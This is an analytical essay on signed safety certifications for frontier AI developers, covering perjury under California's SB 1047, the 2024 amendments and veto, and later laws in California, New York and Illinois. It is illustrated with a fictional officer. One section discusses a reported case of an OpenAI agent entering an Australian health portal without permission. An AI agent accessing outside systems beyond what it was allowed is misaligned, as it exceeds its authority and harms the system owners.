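In the easiest case, Adler commits perjury by certifying compliance when she knows that Acme skipped a test its protocol required. It makes no difference that the model never hurt anyone or that she considered the test pointless. She would have a defence if she honestly read the protocol as allowing the omission, say because another test covered the same risk. The prosecution would need more than the word of the engineer who told her, but a message about the test might be enough corroboration. If Adler corrected the certification a week later, the jury could, but need not, take this as a sign that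 she had not intended to deceive.

Now suppose that Acme ran every test. Adler certifies that the risk of a serious cyberattack is low, because she and her team believe it, and six months later someone uses the model to shut down a power grid. This is the situation in Y Combinator's letter, and it is not perjury. It isn't clear that Adler's statement was even false, since unlikely events sometimes happen. She could be guilty only if she had not believed her own estimate. The defendant in *People v. Dixon* argued that contrary facts could not prove his testimony false because he had stated it as an opinion. The court declined to adopt a rule that would have made such testimony almost impossible to prosecute. So if Adler had told a colleague that the risk was high, calling her statement an estimate would not protect her. The same test applies to the officer a16z describes, who leaves out a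 dire consequence. If she never thought of it, or thought it too remote to mention, she has not certified anything she knew to be false.

In another version, Adler signs between two meetings without reading the document, and a team turns out to have skipped a test. If she trusted the staff who prepared it and honestly believed that Acme had complied, the 1898 decision protects her, even though ten minutes' reading might have exposed the problem. But if she signed without any view on whether Acme had complied, she knew that she did not know, and section 125 applies. Prosecutors would find this hard to prove, and would also have to show that she knew she was signing under penalty of perjury. The document's description of how she verified compliance would help them, because it would presumably list materials that Adler knew she had never opened. She could reply that she had not read that passage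 either, but this would make a poor impression on a jury.

The hardest case is an officer with doubts. Suppose an engineer warns Adler that the records of one test look fabricated. She certifies compliance without qualification and without investigating, and the records turn out to be fabricated. If she considered the warning and honestly concluded that the engineer was mistaken, she is not guilty. If she thought the engineer was as likely to be right as wrong, she did not believe what she signed, and her conduct is close to what section 125 describes. Most people with doubts are somewhere in between, and Garoutte did not specify how confident a person must be to count as believing something.

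Adler could protect herself by writing the doubt down, since section 125 covers only unqualified statements. The certification had to assess the risk that the protocol would fail, so doubts about safety fit there, but it had no obvious place for doubts about compliance. Her honest statement might be "Acme complied, except that I could not confirm one test," but the state could have treated that as a failure to certify.

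### Objections that the reply does not settle

Brookings reported a warning that an ambitious prosecutor might use the perjury clause as a weapon. In the May letter, Wiener offered the reassurance that only the Attorney General could sue, and that Attorneys General use such powers sparingly. But that restriction concerned civil lawsuits. Elected district attorneys bring most criminal cases in California, and Wiener cited nothing that would have stopped one from charging an officer with perjury.

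Brookings answered that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove. The claim is plausible but difficult to assess, because neither Brookings nor Wiener nor a16z gave figures. Prosecutors do sometimes charge people with perjury over signed forms. In *People v. Flores* (1995), a jury convicted a man of perjury on a driver's licence application, the kind of document Wiener used as an example, and acquitted him over an application for an identification card.

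A general rate of prosecution would be a poor guide to the risk for an AI executive. Hardly anyone checks most signed forms, but investigators would go straight to the developer's certification after a mass-casualty attack. The risk would probably have been tiny in ordinary years and quite real after a disaster, when jurors might struggle to believe that a mistake was honest. Arguing that prosecutions are rare also weakens supporters' case for the penalty, because a threat that nobody expects to be carried out does little to keep officers truthful. Brookings more or less accepted this, describing the penalty mainly as a way to emphasise the need for truth and doubting that removing it would make much difference.

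The objection about vague duties is stronger. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, DeepLearning.AI, the education company of the AI researcher Andrew Ng, asks how developers can determine what harms a model might cause, and declare under penalty of perjury that they have done so, if even leading researchers are not sure.

One answer is that vagueness protects the defendant. A prosecutor will struggle to prove that Adler knew she had not complied if nobody can say what compliance required, and her honest reading of an unclear duty would count as an honest belief. Section 125 complicates this. Suppose Acme's lawyers tell Adler that nobody can know whether its safeguards are "reasonable" until a court rules on them. If she then certifies compliance without qualification, a prosecutor could argue that she knew she did not know whether Acme had complied. The 1898 decision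 probably still protects her if she thought the safeguards were reasonable. But that case was about a face in a photograph, and how its rule applies to a legal judgement on which experts disagree is not obvious. This argument, which the critics did not make, is stronger than most of theirs.

In response to the complaint, Wiener said that negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care and is vaguer than the bill. He was right, but negligence law does not require anyone to swear that they have been careful. He also invited both firms to suggest clearer wording and wrote in July that he was still waiting for detailed proposals.

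Another worry is that capable people would refuse a job that required signing the certification, or that companies would fill it with someone less scrupulous. a16z predicted a "chilling effect" on developers in general, but offered no evidence that executives would turn down jobs. Wiener argued that penalties for perjury are common across many industries and that the large AI companies had already promised to do the testing, so a truthful certification should not have been hard to sign. Companies have also continued to find chief executives since Sarbanes-Oxley attached criminal penalties to their certifications, though accounting has more settled standards than AI safety.

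The risk to startups was smaller than a16z suggested, but slightly larger than Wiener acknowledged. Under the Assembly committee's text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model, whatever the fine-tuning cost. At the price implied by the bill's main threshold, $100 million for 10^26 operations, that much computing costs about $30 million. A few well-funded startups might have spent that much, but the typical company in Y Combinator's programme was very unlikely to.

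a16z's remaining prediction was that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, which would dilute the useful information. It cited a study of financial reporting by Impink and colleagues, who found that beyond a certain point more disclosure goes with worse decisions by analysts. An officer would not have needed such a list to avoid perjury, but cautious lawyers would probably have recommended one anyway. The harm would probably have been smaller than in finance, because the state would have had few certifications to read: the Senate Judiciary Committee thought that only a handful of companies could reach the bill's threshold.

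### Which claims held up

Y Combinator's claim was false because failing to anticipate misuse is not perjury. The comparison with product liability was confused, because perjury law punishes a false statement whether or not the product harms anyone. The claim about incarceration in *From the New World* was false for the same reason, and so was Midha's suggestion that developers would be criminally liable for what their users did.

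Chamber of Progress exaggerated, because failing to imagine a harm is not a crime. But a company that certified it had ruled out hazardous capabilities while believing this was impossible would have been at legal risk under section 125. Midha also exaggerated the risk of jail. The offence was real, but it applied to people who signed certifications, and very few startups would have had to file one. Wiener exaggerated in the other direction. He could not know that the bill would never send anyone to prison, and in May he had defended its criminal penalties as appropriate.

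a16z's introduction to the Midha interview was accurate if "misrepresenting" means knowingly misrepresenting. The interviewer's phrase about criminal liability "in some cases", which Wiener called misleading, was also accurate. In August, a16z correctly said that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgements, but it overstated how easily a wrong judgement could become a crime.

These objections were partly sound, mostly because the bill combined open-ended duties with an unqualified statement. A knowledge qualifier backed by a duty to inquire would have let an officer with doubts sign truthfully and kept deliberate lies punishable. a16z instead urged Wiener to "seriously reconsider" the whole provision. Amendments later in August removed the penalty of perjury, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Guide to SB 1047*.

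## The August 2024 amendments that removed perjury and kept the signature

On August 15, 2024, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 with amendments that kept the officer's signature but removed the penalty of perjury. Nathan Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The certification became a "statement of compliance", which the developer would send to the Attorney General because the amendments dropped the planned Frontier Model Division. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill.

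The new standard made the officer's position easier. Attesting that tests give reasonable assurance against a catastrophe largely means vouching for the model, while attesting to reasonable care means vouching for the company's conduct. Calvin defined reasonable care as the care "a reasonable person would have taken in that situation", and said the change reflected the fact that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

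The amended bill also told courts to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care by weighing factors that included the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how both compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. An officer could check in the company's own records whether it had followed its protocol. Comparing the company with its competitors would have been harder, although the amendments helped by making every developer publish a redacted protocol. The bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so the officer also had to vouch that the company had not released one.

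After the change of recipient, the statements would have gone to the Attorney General, who, unlike the Division, had no duty to review them or publish findings from them. But the Attorney General could sue, and so was the office most likely to use the statements as evidence.

### Who asked for the change

The clearest written request came from the AI developer Anthropic (2024). In a July 23 letter to Appropriations Committee chair Buffy Wicks, it offered to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes, chiefly abolishing the Division and ending most pre-harm enforcement. Among "minor changes", Anthropic also asked the legislature to remove criminal penalties and "legal terms like 'perjury'", which it considered inessential to the bill's main objectives.

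Y Combinator's founders had already attacked the penalty in June, and ten days after Anthropic's letter, a16z urged Wiener to reconsider the certification.

Some press coverage nevertheless credited Anthropic with the perjury change. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) described the change while discussing the company's contributions. The article isn't a reliable guide to those contributions, because it also suggests that Anthropic got the bill to drop the Attorney General's power to sue companies in breach, which the final bill kept. In a statement quoted there, Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, without listing them, and had addressed the core concerns of "many others in the industry". Calvin credited conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers.

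Anthropic asked for the change three weeks before it happened, but these documents do not show that Wiener made it because of Anthropic. Two months of public argument about jail had given him enough reason to drop the penalty. His office maintained that opponents had misrepresented the penalty.

Anthropic did not directly ask to remove the signature, but it did propose that developers publish their protocols instead of filing them and "various other documents" with the Division. Read broadly, that proposal would also have ended the certification. Wiener accepted publication but kept the filing and the signature. Calvin's overview gives no reason for keeping them, and Wiener may have kept the signature simply because critics were complaining about jail.

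### What the officer would have signed

The final text is the enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed and sent to the governor. Section 22603(f) required a developer to submit a statement of compliance every year, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. This requirement applied as long as the model, or any derivative the developer controlled, remained in commercial or public use.

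Section 22603(h) required an earlier statement, within 30 days after the developer first released the model or first used it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. If Acme, the hypothetical developer in the earlier examples, used a new model to write its own software, it would have owed the Attorney General this statement even if no customer had access. But the annual duty depended on commercial or public use, so Acme might have owed only that one statement for a model it never offered to anyone else, unless a court treated its internal work as commercial use.

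The Assembly privacy committee's June proposal had included a similar 30-day filing but did not say who should sign it. The enrolled bill required "a statement described by subdivision (f)", which a senior officer had to sign.

The amended bill also still let a developer release a modified version of a model without a new 30-day statement if it had already filed one for the original. For example, Acme could file in January, retrain the model substantially in March and release the new version without another statement until the following January, provided the retraining stayed below the threshold that would make the result a new covered model. This spared developers a filing for every minor update, but the latest signed risk assessment could describe a model that had since changed considerably.

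The August amendments removed the oath but still required each statement to contain the two risk assessments that a16z had worried about officers swearing to. One covered the critical harms the model might cause, and the other covered the risk that the protocol would not prevent them. The first also had to give the result of the developer's assessment before release.

The officer's account of their checks had to list the materials reviewed and give contact details for any third parties the company had relied on. The Attorney General could then ask an outside testing firm whether it had approved what the officer said it had. The bill did not require contact details for the company's own staff. If Ruth Adler, Acme's fictional chief technology officer, relied on sub-certifications from her managers, she would presumably have had to list those documents but not name the managers.

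The bill did not say how much the officer had to review. Adler could have read a two-page summary from her safety team, said so in the statement, and met this requirement. The health-care certification is stricter because its signer must have made "reasonable inquiry". The drafters relied on disclosure instead, presumably expecting an officer to be embarrassed to tell the Attorney General that she had read two pages. Whether this worked would have depended on someone in the Attorney General's office reading the statements and complaining about thin ones.

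From January 1, 2026, the Attorney General could also have obtained an independent auditor's report on the same duties. The auditor would have had to identify any non-compliance and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough power to do the job. Any contradiction between the report and the officer's signed statement would have been easy to see, but the bill didn't coordinate their dates, so an officer could have signed before the auditor reported.

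The statement gave an officer who knew that the company had not complied no obvious way to say so. But the bill's whistleblower section counted corporate officers as employees and prohibited a developer from retaliating against an employee who told the Attorney General about non-compliance. Adler could therefore have refused to sign and reported the reason, with some legal protection for her job. For an officer under pressure from her own board, this protection was probably more useful than the removal of the perjury penalty.

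The public might have been able to see the statement too. The bill exempted the Attorney General's copies of the protocol and the auditor's report from California's Public Records Act, but it did not exempt the statement of compliance. A general exemption in the Act might still have blocked a request for it.

### What a false statement would have cost

The enrolled bill set no specific fine for false statements in the officer's document. Section 22606 let the Attorney General sue over any violation of the act, but the available remedies depended on what the violation had led to. Press reports, however, suggested that a civil penalty for lying had replaced the criminal one. Fortune (2024), following Wiener's account, described "a civil rather than criminal penalty" for lying to the government. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*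 (2024) reported that the bill "now imposes only civil penalties for false statements to authorities".

| Remedy against the developer | When available | Amount if training cost $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for a first violation | The violation causes harm, or is an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Up to $10 million |
| Fine for a later violation | Same condition | Up to $30 million |
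| Injunction or declaration | Any violation, subject to the court's usual tests | None |
| Damages, including punitive damages | Listed separately from the fines | No fixed cap |
| Attorney's fees | Listed separately from the fines | No fixed cap |

The caps are 10 percent and 30 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, so they would be $100 million and $300 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power.

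Some summaries left out the condition about harm. The law firm Pillsbury, for example, described the 10 and 30 percent penalties as applying to violations generally. Calvin's overview and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* both stated the condition correctly. Bodily harm to one person, theft, or property damage was enough to meet it, even if the harm was not one of the bill's critical harms. If Acme neglected its security duties and someone stole the model, the theft itself might have qualified.

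A false statement would rarely meet the condition by itself. If Adler certifies compliance knowing that Acme skipped a required test, and no harm results, the Attorney General can get a fine only by showing a threat to public safety. If someone uses the model in an attack that the missing test would have led Acme to prevent, Acme faces a fine because skipping the test contributed to the attack. To get a separate fine for the false statement, the Attorney General would have to argue that an honest one would have prompted the state to intervene in time, which might be true but is hard to prove.

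Acme could even have argued that a false statement did not violate the act, because the bill required a developer to submit a statement of compliance and Acme had submitted one. The Attorney General could reply that an invented account of how Adler checked is not "a description of the process used by the signing officer". This reply is convincing when the false statement is about how Adler checked, and somewhat less so when it is the bare claim that Acme complied.

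The bill did explicitly say that an auditor "shall not knowingly make a material misrepresentation" in the audit report, and it set fines for auditors who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly. Those fines did not depend on harm and could reach $10 million in total for related violations. An auditor who falsely reported that Acme had run its tests could therefore have been fined in circumstances where Acme could not, even if Acme's own officer had told the same lie. I see no good reason to treat them differently, because the officer would usually know more about the tests than the auditor did.

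Injunctions were the main remedy where no harm had occurred. A court could have ordered Acme to run the missing test and file an accurate statement, and Acme might have had to pay the state's legal fees. Calvin stressed that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. But Anthropic (2024) called the power to seek injunctions before any harm "a vector for overreach" in its second letter on the bill, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21.

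A statement the officer knew to be false would have mattered more after a disaster, when it would have been strong evidence of fraud. The bill allowed punitive damages under section 3294 of the Civil Code, which covers oppression, fraud and malice. Even then, the developer would have paid the damages, because the duty to submit the statement fell on the company and the bill set no penalty for the officer who signed it.

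After the August amendments, a false certification could no longer lead to prosecution of the officer or, in most cases, a fine for the company. Anthropic had complained in July that the earlier text let the state seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". But its letter that month proposed to keep enforcement before harm for companies that made "materially false statements" about their safety protocols, so its version would have been stricter on this point than the one that passed.

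### The existing law on false filings

Calvin wrote that the statements would "conform with existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency", but did not say which law he meant. The bill stated that its duties were cumulative and that it did not limit other laws, so any that applied would still apply.

The most likely candidate is section 115 of the Penal Code. GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 1307* (2026), a copy of a recent act amending that section, describes the existing offence, a felony, as knowingly offering "a false or forged instrument" for filing, registration or recording in a public office. To use it against Adler, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a compliance statement is an "instrument", a word that more obviously describes a property deed, and that submitting the statement to the Attorney General counts as filing it in a public office.

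If the prosecutor succeeded, an officer who lied deliberately would still have faced a felony charge after August. The *Section-By-Section Summary* was right that the bill itself contained no criminal penalties, but that did not make lying in the statement lawful. The amendment would have mattered more to an officer with doubts, because Section 125's rule on unqualified statements is part of perjury law and would no longer have applied to her.

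### An officer signing in July 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, reportedly entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August. Suppose that SB 1047, which never became law, had been in force and covered the model, and that OpenAI's annual statement had been due in July.

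The officer would have been attesting to compliance with all of section 22603, including its rule on reporting safety incidents. That rule gave a developer 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. (Anthropic had asked for 15 days, arguing that a shorter deadline would distract the people responding.) If nobody at the company knew in July, the 72 hours had not started. The officer could then truthfully have attested to compliance with the reporting rule, which has something like a built-in knowledge qualifier.

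The answer changes if a junior employee knew about the incident. If a monitoring system flagged the agent's activity in June and an engineer read the alert and closed it, the Attorney General could argue that the company learned of the incident then. That would make the July statement false even though the officer believed it. The argument is weaker if the activity was recorded only in a log that nobody opened, because it is not obvious that a company has learned something none of its staff has read.

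The event also may not have counted as an incident under the bill. The bill listed an agent acting "other than at the request of a user" as one type of incident, but the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. The bill defined critical infrastructure by the effect of its loss on security, health or safety in California, so an attack on an Australian health portal would not naturally fit the definition. The Attorney General could have argued more strongly that the entry showed a failure of controls that could recur somewhere more dangerous.

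The officer would have found other duties harder to vouch for. A developer had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could reliably attribute a model's actions to that model, and had to implement its protocol as written. A delay of about two months in discovering what an agent had done suggests weak monitoring but does not prove a lack of reasonable care. But if the protocol promised a weekly review of agents' activity on outside systems and nobody had carried it out, the July statement would have been false whatever the officer believed.

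An officer could honestly have written that the company had identified no reportable incident, and listed the logs and reports behind that conclusion. To state that no agent had entered an outside system without permission, she would have needed some way of knowing it. If she knew that the company's monitoring might miss such an entry, that information belonged in the required assessment of the protocol's weaknesses.

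The bill would not have required the officer to correct her July statement in August. If the event counted as an incident, the company would have had 72 hours to report it, and the Attorney General could have compared that report with what the officer said she had reviewed. If it did not count, the next statement would not have been due until the following July. A duty to update a statement that turns out to be wrong would have fixed this with little extra burden.

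### Passage and veto

The amendments won over some critics but not others. Anthropic wrote on August 21 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, acknowledged the improvements in an August 19 letter but still opposed the bill, partly because the standards and evaluations needed to carry it out were "significantly underdeveloped". Neither letter mentioned perjury or the officer's signature, but Lofgren and Eshoo's objection is relevant to the signature because an officer cannot easily vouch for compliance when experts have not agreed how to measure it.

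Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI was harsher, saying in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance". He was thinking of academic and open-source developers. For a signing officer, the changes were substantial because they removed the risk of a perjury charge and most of the company's exposure to fines for a false statement.

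The Assembly passed the bill 49–15 on August 28, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The Senate approved the amended version 29–9 the next day, according to the office's announcement, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. He did not discuss the statement of compliance or the officer's signature, so the veto is not evidence that he objected to either.

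## The laws that passed in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models since Newsom's veto, and none requires an executive to sign a statement about safety. California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a rewritten version in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Each law requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it, and prohibits false statements about that compliance. Outside auditors in Illinois will have to sign a document about a developer's compliance starting in 2028, but none of the three laws requires anyone else to do so.

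Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois copied much of its wording.

### California's ban on false statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places duties on developers and public bodies, not on individual officers. A large frontier developer must publish its framework, publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. Nobody has to sign, verify or swear to any of these documents. The bill mentions officers and directors only in its whistleblower provisions, which require the company to share employees' anonymous reports with them each quarter.

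In its findings, the legislature justified compulsory reporting by noting that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The findings do not cover who inside a company should answer for the accuracy of its reports.

SB 53 relies instead on its false-statement prohibition, which covers large developers' claims about following their frameworks and all frontier developers' statements about catastrophic risk from their models and how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but face no fine under it.

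Perjury requires a false statement, but this prohibition also covers misleading ones. Suppose that Acme, the invented developer, promises ten tests in its framework and lists nine in its report on a new model. The report could mislead even if every line were true, because many readers would assume that Acme had run all ten. The prohibition also applies to statements made to any audience, so it should cover Acme's confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services as well as its website.

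SB 53 exempts good-faith statements only if they were also reasonable. A company that makes an honest but careless mistake therefore has no defence under the law, although an officer who makes the same kind of mistake does not commit perjury.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the exemption among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum was $1 million. Without the exemption, a developer would have been liable for a false statement even if it had checked carefully and had good reason to believe what it wrote. The exemption works rather like a knowledge qualifier combined with a duty to inquire.

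The cut in the penalty is harder to defend. The $1 million maximum is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, and trivial for the biggest. Only the Attorney General can sue. The amount depends on the violation's severity, so many penalties would presumably be below the maximum.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047, the vetoed bill, about lies that cause no harm, because its fines do not depend on harm or a threat to public safety. A developer that falsely claimed to have run a test, without causing harm, would usually have escaped a fine under SB 1047 but could be fined up to $1 million under SB 53. If the developer's own framework required the test, skipping it would be a separate violation that could bring a second penalty. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, so it is unclear whether the developer would owe more for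 repeating the false claim in three reports.

### Whose good faith?

The exemption raises a problem that a signature would have helped solve. Suppose Acme reports that it completed all ten tests, but the tenth stopped early. An engineer knew this, but her manager told the communications team that testing was finished, and the employee there who wrote the report believed it. It is unclear whether Acme made the statement in good faith.

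SB 53 does not specify whose belief counts when a corporation publishes something. The Attorney General could argue that Acme knew about the test because its engineer did. Acme could respond that the employee who wrote the report had no reason to doubt the manager. A court would have to work out who was responsible for the statement, which may be difficult if a dozen people edited the document.

If Ruth Adler, Acme's fictional chief technology officer, had signed the report and described her checks, as SB 1047's statement of compliance would have required, the court could start by asking what she believed and whether her checks were reasonable. Acme might still be liable for what the engineer knew, but at least one person could not plausibly claim that accuracy was someone else's job. That personal responsibility, which has little to do with the threat of prison, is probably the most useful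 thing California gave up when it dropped the signature.

The whistleblower provisions partly make up for the loss. SB 53's anonymous reporting channel, which resembles the one in SB 1047's April 16 text, is open to employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. If the engineer is one of them and reports the test, the company must update her monthly on its investigation and share her report within the quarter with its officers and directors, except any she accuses. Acme would then struggle to show that it was reasonable to keep repeating the claim. But a quarter is a long time in this industry, and the channel doesn't help if the engineer never reports the test.

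The public may not learn about such cases unless the Attorney General sues. From January 2027, California must publish yearly reports on safety incidents and on what whistleblowers have told the Attorney General, but both reports must be anonymised and aggregated.

### What a developer need not claim

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 never requires a developer to claim that it has complied. The developer's report on a new model must summarise the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the "other steps taken" to fulfil the framework. A developer can list the steps it took without claiming that these were all the steps it had promised. The ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat, but the Attorney General would have to prove that the list implied it was complete.

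The report is also due by the time the model is released, so it cannot cover how well the company keeps its promises afterward. Acme's framework might require monthly checks for intruders gaining access to the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that someone would need to copy the model. If Acme later stops doing the checks, it violates SB 53. But it doesn't have to publish any statement about the checks that could prove false, and a regulator with no power to audit may never find out that they stopped.

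Under SB 53, an officer's sign-off becomes binding only if the company's own framework requires it. The framework must describe "internal governance practices" to ensure the company follows it, but the company chooses those practices. Suppose Acme's framework requires Adler to approve every release in writing after reviewing the test results. Acme then has to obtain her approval each time or risk a penalty of up to $1 million. New York and Illinois have the same rule, with higher penalties for repeat violations.

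This is weaker than a statutory signature because Acme can remove the promise, as long as it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. A company may also prefer to describe a committee, since a committee's approval exposes no one in particular. A developer could still voluntarily name a signing officer to show that it takes the framework seriously, and the state would then hold the company to that commitment. Few may do so, because competitors that promised less would face less legal risk.

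### California's new rules for AI auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit AI companies. One of them, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

The other is SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the law, requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. These are auditors that the agency has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. The law does not require any executive or auditor to sign anything. A recognised auditor must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and governance, but the report does not cover whether any developer has complied with SB 53.

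Developers also do not have to hire any of these auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes California as "taking the lead on assessing AI’s safety risks", a generous description given that the law leaves the assessments voluntary.

Under SB 813, if someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the recognised standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence, which gives a cautious company some reason to commission one. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or removing auditors, and these must take account of material misrepresentations in their audit reports. An auditor who helped Acme hide a skipped test would therefore risk losing the state's recognition, although SB 813 sets no fine for either of them.

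### New York's rewritten act

Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. In her memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she announced an agreement to add published frameworks with standardised criteria and a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. The original text used SB 1047's term "safety and security protocols", according to a summary on JD Supra. It also required developers to designate senior personnel as responsible for compliance.

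The amendment repealed and replaced the whole article, and the new text omits the duty to designate senior personnel. As in California, the framework must describe internal governance practices, but these need not make a particular executive responsible. Designation would have given the state someone to question and made it harder for executives to argue afterwards that nobody had been in charge, though it would not have produced an attestation.

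In other respects, New York's text makes a false statement slightly easier to prove than California's. California requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" matters such as testing and security, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. A detailed account of a procedure is easier to disprove than a general description of an approach, because it can be compared with the company's records. New York's maximum penalty for a false statement is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

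New York also requires a disclosure statement, which California does not. According to the New York State Senate's text, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one. Developers file the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which administers the act. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three contacts. A private company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did so in the past five years.

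The company must file and update this statement, but the act does not name a signer. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. False information can cost the company $1,000 for each day it goes uncorrected. By contrast, neither New York nor California requires a company to correct a statement about its safety framework that it later discovers was wrong. A developer must update the state when a key contact leaves, but it has no similar duty when it learns that a published test result was mistaken. Repeating the result after that would probably break the false-statement ban, and leaving it on the website might too.

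The first contact, who receives the government's inquiries, doesn't have to know whether the company followed its framework, and could be an outside lawyer or a junior employee.

### Could New York add a signature by regulation?

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the office has considerable freedom over how to run it. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the office can make rules. It decides the form and content of the disclosure statement, and may also consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The Department of Financial Services already collects signed cybersecurity certifications every year from the financial companies it regulates.

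The office could easily add a signature line to the disclosure form, and I doubt a developer would bother to challenge it. But the signer would be vouching only for the addresses and shareholdings on the form. To get an attestation about safety, the office would have to require the developer to report that it had complied with its framework and have an officer sign the report.

It is less clear whether the act allows this. The office could argue that a statement of compliance is information about safety, and that the act's list of possible requirements is open-ended. Developers could reply that every example in the list concerns material a company would have anyway, such as its protocols or information gathered after an incident. They could add that the legislature had just removed a milder duty to designate senior staff, so it probably did not mean to let an agency impose a stricter one.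 The developers' argument seems somewhat better to me, but a modest rule might survive, such as one that let the officer rely on reasonable inquiry.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies to start preparing for the act's transparency duties now. Much of that work should be familiar to companies that already comply with SB 53.

### Illinois and the lead auditor

Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit of frontier developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California and New York. It has the same false-statement prohibition and exemption, and it adopts New York's penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The sections that set out developers' duties do not require any officer to sign.

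From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer must provide the same information as in New York, but must renew the statement every year. The agency decides the statement's form, so it too could probably require a signature. The penalty for uncorrected false information is also $1,000 a day. Illinois did not give the agency New York's broad power to consider new reporting requirements.

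The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before its audit duty starts. The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models, and the company may not make payment depend on the results. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires anything similar.

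The lead auditor must sign the report, "certifying the results of the audit". The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and describe any material deviations. For each deviation, the auditor gives the developer's reasons and may recommend improvements. The report must also explain the auditor's methods, list the kinds of information reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest.

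Under the act's text, the audit covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of internal risk and the false-statement prohibition. It does not cover the separate sections on whistleblowers or on reporting incidents within 72 hours, although an auditor could reach incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them. Skadden describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the act.

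Including the false-statement prohibition may turn out to be the most valuable part of the audit requirement. To check compliance with it, an auditor has to compare the company's claims about its framework with its records, which is nobody's routine job in California or New York. If Acme published in 2028 that it had completed all ten tests, the lead auditor would have to consider whether this was true before certifying that Acme had substantially complied.

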